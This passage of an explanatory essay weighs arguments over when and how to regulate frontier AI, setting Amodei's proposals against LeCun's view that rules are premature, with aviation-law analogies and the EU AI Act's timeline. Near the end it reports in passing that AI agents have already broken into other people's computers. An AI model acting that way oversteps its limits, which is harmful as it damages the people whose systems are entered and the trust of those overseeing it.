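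A selfish motive does not make a proposal wrong. General Electric and other engine makers helped the FAA decide which failures were most dangerous, which made aviation safer. But the FAA could order repairs whether or not the manufacturers agreed. Amodei's November plan partly answers Karpf, because it would give the government power over Anthropic too. Until a law exists, the companies control the pace and the information. Ball points to Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

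Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects to a more basic assumption. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly, a view Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence theory of alignment". Amodei wants far more regulation than LeCun does, but on this reading both expect careful engineering to be enough. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster unless someone used the time to solve that problem.

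### Rules before a working design

LeCun thinks it is too early for most of this. In 2019, he wrote that until researchers have at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". In 2023, he and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, opposed a proposed six-month pause on similar grounds (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). Bengio answered in the 2019 debate that uncertainty about future AI was no reason to put off thinking about it.

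Amodei's change of mind partly supports LeCun. According to Ball, Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been premature because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. A pause that year would have used up time, and researchers would probably have learned little from it about the agents that caused trouble in 2026.

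Early rules can also regulate the wrong thing. Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computing. If the computing needed for the same ability falls to a third each year, then after two years engineers could train an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the computing and no licence. In a related problem, the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

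LeCun also told Fridman that the greatest danger from AI is that a few companies will control it, and with it most of what people read and hear. Rules that only a rich company can afford to follow would make this more likely. This is a serious drawback of such rules, although lawmakers could reduce it by applying the strictest ones only to the most capable models.

Waiting is also risky, because if lawmakers don't start until there is a working design, the design may be in use everywhere before the law takes effect. The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a coherent line of code, but now they do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

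LeCun's comparison with regulating jet airlines in 1925 counts against his argument here. In 1926, the United States passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. In 1944, 52 countries negotiated the Chicago Convention, the treaty that still governs international aviation. The first jet airliner did not enter service until 1952. The act and the treaty created institutions that could learn about aircraft nobody had yet designed. Neither included instructions for building a jet engine, which would have been useless or harmful.

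Lawmakers in 1926 were regulating aeroplanes that already existed and were already crashing, and their rules mainly concerned commercial flying. LeCun could point this out in reply, and it fits his distinction between products and research. But AI agents also exist already, and they have already broken into other people's computers. They may be to LeCun's future machines what propeller aircraft were to jets. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of his scepticism about superintelligence and oppose drastic restrictions on AI, still favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help people learn what the risks are. A duty to report failures would be useful whether LeCun's design succeeds or LLMs continue to improve, and it would give the first engineers to build his machine a record of how earlier AI systems failed.
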